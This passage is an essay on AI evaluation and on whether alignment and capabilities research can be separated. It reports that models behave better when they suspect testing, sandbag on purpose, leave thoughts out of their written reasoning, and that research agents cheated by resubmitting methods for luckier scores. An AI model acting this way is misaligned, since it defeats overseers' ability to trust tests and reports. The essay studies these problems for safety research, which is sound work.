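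If a harness only helps a model remember what it has already worked out, it seems fair to count this as elicitation, since we wouldn't test a person's reasoning by taking away their notes every few minutes. A harness that contained hints about the games would be different. Harding and Sharadin would look for the conditions under which each model does best, but they also think very elaborate software around a model makes it a new system. By their standard, 62.7% was a minimum estimate of what GPT-6 Astra could do, and 99.9% is the score of either the same model under better conditions or a larger system that includes it, depending on how much of the work the harness did.

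### Can a test measure good judgement?

Good judgement seems harder to test without deciding what is worth aiming for. The research group Epoch AI tried to test it by giving models the kind of work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, rather than only answer questions with easily checked solutions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they graded the results by the standards they apply to people.

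In October, the leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

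Some of these faults may come from too little effort. Settling for a first attempt is like measuring each block once, and a harness that made models revise their work might help. Picking out the key findings requires a sense of what matters, but here that means what matters to Epoch and its readers. A gang of swindlers could grade models in the same way on the work its members do, and a high score would show that a model was good at planning frauds.

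*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement about AI safety research more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. *TASTE* kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. A model had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

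A model that guessed at random would be right half the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the best models at other tasks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

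Low scores on TASTE don't necessarily mean that a model reasons badly. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. If these 74 pairs were among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question in such pairs. A model that consistently prefers the other proposal may be applying a different standard, much as the losing chess program does, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

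The researchers sometimes disagreed because one had misread a proposal, and sometimes because they had different views on whether a technique would work, which someone could test by trying it. In those cases, agreement with experts is a reasonable proxy for being right. But researchers may also prefer a proposal because they consider one danger more urgent than another, and then a high score would partly reflect sharing, or at least predicting, their priorities.

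*TastyBench*, another attempt to test research judgement, similarly separates tactical choices from strategic ones, which include knowing "which problems actually matter". A goal-neutral definition can easily cover the tactical choices. It can also cover the strategic ones if someone else supplies the larger aim, such as preventing disasters. Without such an aim, judging which problems matter requires some other standard.

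A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggested a way to test judgement without relying on agreement. Researchers would take a model whose training ended just after the publication of DiffPure, a defense against attacks on image-recognition systems, and ask it how to defeat DiffPure. They would then compare its ideas with DiffAttack, a method that later worked. This would measure skill at achieving a goal the tester had set, but not whether the goal was worth pursuing. It might also miss good ideas that nobody had tried.

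Results on this test also depend on elicitation. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. More time might have improved both the researchers' choices and the model's. But if the researchers changed their minds after thinking longer, the answers that count as correct would change too.

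So even these tests measure how well a model meets standards that particular people have chosen. A model can meet those standards without sharing the values behind them, as it can when detecting toxic language.

### When a model suspects a test

Solving a hard problem in a test shows that a model can solve it, whatever the model thinks the test is for, but a model may behave well in a test only because it thinks someone is watching. Shevlane and colleagues anticipated this in 2023 and listed the ability to tell testing from real use as a dangerous capability.

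The problem is now common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That doesn't mean the model was sure or that the thought changed its behavior, but other experiments suggest that such thoughts do affect behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

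Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects it is being tested and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects this in 96% of test cases, testers will see it misbehave in 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4% of cases. If it suspects this in only 10% of ordinary use, its rate in ordinary use will be 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.1%, and running the same test more times wouldn't correct the error.

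Capability tests can also go wrong. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can partly counter this, because better elicitation may bring out the hidden ability, and one clear success is strong evidence that the model has it. They have no equally good way to show that a model would never misbehave. Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models should also be better at concealing that they know they are being tested, which makes the problem harder to detect.

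Testers often read a model's written reasoning to learn whether it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. UK AISI found that, without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular thoughts out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

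Testers can't measure a system's intelligence and its final goals separately, even if the two can vary independently. The more capable a model is, the less its good behavior in a test reveals about what it would do elsewhere.

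## Can alignment research be separated from capabilities research?

If a model's good behavior in tests becomes weaker evidence of its alignment as the model becomes more capable, researchers have a reason to improve its alignment without making it more capable. People who ask whether this is possible often confuse three claims, which are easier to tell apart using the example of a racing car.

One claim is that alignment and capability are different properties, as a car's braking and engine power are. A second is that alignment work need not advance capabilities. This doesn't follow from the first, because better brakes let a driver brake later into corners and finish a lap sooner with the same engine. A third claim is that different staff with different budgets can do the two kinds of work, which is possible whether or not alignment work advances capabilities.

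The orthogonality thesis supports at most the claim that capability and alignment are different properties, since it allows a highly capable agent to be badly misaligned. As Bostrom noted, it leaves open how easily engineers could give such an agent a particular goal. His graph shows which agents are possible, but not how to get from one to another. Perhaps every practical method that improves a model's goals also makes it more capable.

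The orthogonality thesis matters more to whether alignment research is needed than to whether it can be separated from capabilities research. If greater intelligence always brought good goals, capabilities research would be enough. Intelligence and goals would still be different properties, just as age and height are different even though children grow taller as they get older.

### Unable or not trying

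In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He gives the example of a human assistant who buys apples because they think their employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned. Researchers now call alignment in this sense intent alignment.

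Christiano chose this narrow definition partly because he thought other problems, such as working out what people really want, were less urgent and would need quite different techniques. This prediction about research could be wrong even if everyone accepted his definition.

He also called the definition extremely imprecise. It isn't clear what it means for an AI to try to do something, and we can't assume it is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution favored humans who had many descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as possible. The distinction also breaks down for very weak systems, because an assistant that can't recognize its employer can hardly be trying to serve them.

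To apply the definition, we have to distinguish an assistant that doesn't know about the oranges from one that doesn't care. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on an early programming model called Codex, proposes counting a model as misaligned if it gives one answer when the user would prefer another, could have given the preferred answer, and could have recognized which of the two the user wanted. What a model "could" do includes abilities that appear only after elicitation.

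The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three correct worked examples, three with subtle bugs, or none. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

This makes sense if Codex was continuing a file the way its training data would. Files with bugs tend to have more bugs further down, and a larger model may be better at picking up the pattern. Suppose a small model solves 20% of problems after correct examples and 17% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 60% and 45%. The large model does better in both cases, but after buggy examples it falls 15 points short of what it can do, compared with 3 points for the small model.

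The Codex result is good evidence that capability and intent alignment can move in opposite directions. It isn't conclusive, since the buggy examples might have confused the model too much for it to write good code. The researchers thought this unlikely because the public code that Codex learned from is full of bugs. They also assumed, without testing, that the model could easily learn to tell when a user wanted correct code.

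*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, defines misalignment much more broadly. It counts an agent as misaligned whenever the developer has to correct it for failing to carry out an instruction correctly or for misjudging what the developer meant. An agent that tries hard but lacks the skill is misaligned by this standard, so making it a better programmer also makes it better aligned. How much alignment and capabilities research overlap therefore depends at least as much on how we define alignment as on how we define intelligence.

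### Judging research by its side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) want researchers to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities research. They call general capability gains that are a side effect of safety work "capabilities externalities." For example, training a model to satisfy its users can make it generally more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Progress on capabilities can also help safety. A model that plans further ahead may be more careful about irreversible actions, though it can also achieve harder goals.

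Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report how a new method affects general capability as well as safety. Suppose a safety score normally rises by one point for every point that models gain in general ability. One method raises the safety score by 10 points and leaves ability unchanged, while another raises both by 15 points. The second method produces the higher safety score, but models would have reached that score anyway as they became more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the first method because it makes a model safer than we would expect from its ability.

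They care about this because they think greater intelligence can either help or harm safety. They write that an agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind, citing Hume as well as Armstrong's defense of the orthogonality thesis. This is a documented link between the thesis and the case for separating the two kinds of research. But the thesis explains only why more capable systems might not be safer. It doesn't establish whether any method can improve safety without also improving capabilities.

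Hendrycks and Mazeika point to anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data, as an example of alignment research that can be separated from capabilities research. More accurate image-recognition models also tend to be better at this, but some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model more accurate. Separation may be harder in other areas.

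Some researchers object that they can't study certain long-term safety problems until models are better at reasoning. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many others are advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. This is sensible advice for an individual researcher, but in giving it they concede that some safety research may depend on somebody's capabilities research.

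### When alignment sells

InstructGPT is the best-known example of alignment work improving a product. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more writing exercises.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 people to write good answers and to rank models' answers. They trained GPT-3 on the good answers, then used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, they trained GPT-3 further to give answers that the second model rated highly.

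People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The last stage of training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had, spending more on alignment was better value at the time than training larger models.

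Alignment research can speed up AI development even when researchers hope to avoid doing so. If alignment makes products much more useful, it will attract customers, and companies can spend the revenue on more capable models.

It is less clear that the training increased capability. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to follow. So a better prompt, without further training, closed part of the gap. The training also made the model worse at some tests of reading and translation, which researchers call an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. InstructGPT was more useful mainly because it tried to do what people asked, as Christiano's definition requires.

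InstructGPT also tried to follow harmful instructions. When told to be toxic, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark can have "safety" in its name and still mostly measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), again including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tested how common this is. They combined 26 chat models' results on twelve capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of it.

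They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, about 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If five models come in the same order except that the second and third swap places, for example, the correlation is 90%. These are some of the results, with scores arranged so that higher always means safer:

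| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
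| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user favors | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the first four benchmarks in the table tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

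The more capable models were better at recognizing what is right but also more sycophantic. We would expect this if moral knowledge doesn't guarantee moral motivation. Ren and colleagues say the difference between knowledge and propensity might explain the result, but warn against relying on that explanation without measurements. They are more critical of the argument that alignment is about "aimability", or how easily people can direct a system, rather than ability. Because scores on benchmarks of alignment with human preferences largely track capability, they think many such distinctions don't mark a real difference.

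That claim is too strong, because two properties can increase together without being the same. The correlations show only that the models companies had built by 2024 tended to improve at both, and the benchmarks may be poor measures of aimability.

Their own results on calibration show how much depends on the measure. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Imagine one model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score takes the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so a lower score is better:

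- Model that is 90% sure: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- Model that is 60% sure: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Calibration looked like a capability when researchers measured it with the Brier score, which favors the more accurate of two equally well-calibrated models. Among the chat models tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

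Ren and colleagues still want the field to define safety research as research whose goals can be measurably separated from general capability, and they want developers of new benchmarks to report how closely scores correlate with that capability. Their results are evidence against assuming that work is separate from capabilities research just because someone calls it safety or alignment.

### Judgement where instructions run out

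In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, as models become smarter and take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Aligning a model with what people intend requires some capability, because the model has to understand their intent. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that only follows instructions literally fails to use its abilities where people most need them, but a model also shouldn't privately decide what someone "really" wants. For instance, if a model predicts that a user will regret sending an angry email, it can say so, but it shouldn't act as though the user had already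 changed their mind.

A more capable model would probably be better at predicting the regret. Whether it then leaves the decision to the user depends on its propensities, which greater capability might not improve. So capabilities research can improve one part of a good behavior without improving the rest.

Mowshowitz also noticed that the new Model Spec drops a distinction much like Christiano's. The old version listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk, and the new one combines them as failures that originate with the model. He would have kept them separate, which seems right because a model that deletes a file by accident probably needs different training from one that deletes it to hide its mistakes.

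OpenAI has often said that alignment makes its models more useful. Its Codex paper predicted that a fully aligned model would be a much more helpful coding assistant, and OpenAI made a similar case for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI doesn't necessarily regard alignment and capability as the same thing. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high alignment tax would give developers a reason to use more capable but unaligned models, which would make no sense if alignment and capability always improved together.

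### AI systems that do alignment research

Capabilities research could also help alignment by producing better alignment researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, reduced ten faults in small models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw how it scored on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents then shared their results and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. A method got an overall score of zero unless it improved every benchmark.

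Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and revise them, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

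If more capable agents are better at this work, progress in capabilities will speed up alignment research. But an AI doing alignment research may not need to be more capable than the model it works on. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Because the capability gap was small, this is weak evidence that a model could align a far more capable one.

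The same kind of agents could presumably make a model better at mathematics if someone gave them mathematics benchmarks instead. Chen and colleagues checked that the safety training didn't significantly reduce scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but a method that raised those scores would have passed the check. Hendrycks and Mazeika would also want to know about such gains.

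AI systems that do research also have to be reasonably well aligned. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts, but cheating would be harder to catch in research that has no benchmark. They also warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment on them would take much longer than half an hour.

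### A machine that only understands

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want to separate understanding from the pursuit of goals in the design of AI itself. They argue that developers have been copying both from humans. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would only try to understand. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would reward good explanations rather than effects on the world.

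Such a system could act as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete old files from a hospital's computers, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that this would seriously harm a patient. If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the action. The Scientist AI doesn't have to care about patients, because people decide how much risk is acceptable.

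Bengio and colleagues separate intelligence from goals more completely than Bostrom did, since their proposed Scientist AI would have no final goals. Yet if they are right, their proposal would bring capabilities and safety research closer together, because more computing power would make the Scientist AI both more accurate and safer. They expect this because its training has a single best solution, and extra computation gets it closer to that solution.

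A Scientist AI might have an incentive to steer events, like the oracles that worried Genewein and colleagues. A forecast that a candidate will win an election, for example, may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. This would remove the incentive, but if many people acted on the forecast, it could be wrong about our world.

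Someone could also easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which plan to follow, as in Armstrong's argument about oracles. A machine that explained the world extremely well would then make anyone who could question it more capable, whatever their goals. Bengio and colleagues even hope that people will use it to help build superintelligent AI, and they think this would be safer than using agents.

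The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues themselves write that it seems impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every case, so people would have to choose which harms to check for and might forget some. If Heylighen is right that a reasoner needs values to judge what is relevant, the Scientist AI would also need some, at least to decide which theories were worth considering. In 2025 the design was a research plan whose main safety claims were based on argument, though none of these objections shows that it can't work.

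### Separate teams

Companies can give alignment research its own staff, but we can't tell from a team's name or budget what its research does. OpenAI's alignment team created InstructGPT, and that work also made OpenAI's models more attractive to customers. Ren and colleagues complain that people often treat research as safety research just because a safety team did it. They add that researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants.

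Having separate teams for alignment and capabilities research may also matter less as AI does more of the work, since both teams could consist largely of copies of the same model with different instructions.

Separate funding for alignment can still be worthwhile when the research overlaps with capabilities, because it could pay for work that companies have less reason to do. Companies have strong reasons to fund capabilities and the kinds of alignment that customers notice, but less reason to fix a fault that customers like. Sycophancy may be one such fault, since people often enjoy hearing that they are right. In Ren and colleagues' results, it got worse as models became more capable.

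### Does the goal-neutral definition lead people to favor separation?

People who define intelligence goal-neutrally nearly all accept that capability and alignment are different properties, which is hardly surprising. They disagree about whether the research is, or should be, separate:

- Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish intelligence from good character and want safety research to have as few effects on capability as possible.
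- Legg thinks a safe system needs good reasoning and a good model of the world, so on his account a lot of capabilities research is also necessary for safety.
- Russell keeps the goal-neutral definition but wants beneficial machines to be the aim of AI research as a whole, which would leave less reason for a separate field of alignment.
- LeCun separates intelligence from the desire to dominate, and expects designers to add safeguards and correct mistakes as part of ordinary engineering.

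If the definition strongly led people to separate alignment from capabilities research, these researchers should agree more than they do, though they are only a few prominent ones. Their views on separation seem to depend more on how dangerous they expect capable systems to be and whether they think the methods that make systems useful will also make them safe.

Defining intelligence to include norms wouldn't settle the question either. Someone who counts good judgement as part of intelligence would call work on that judgement capabilities research. But they could still notice that larger models were better at science and also more sycophantic, and hire a separate team to work on the sycophancy.
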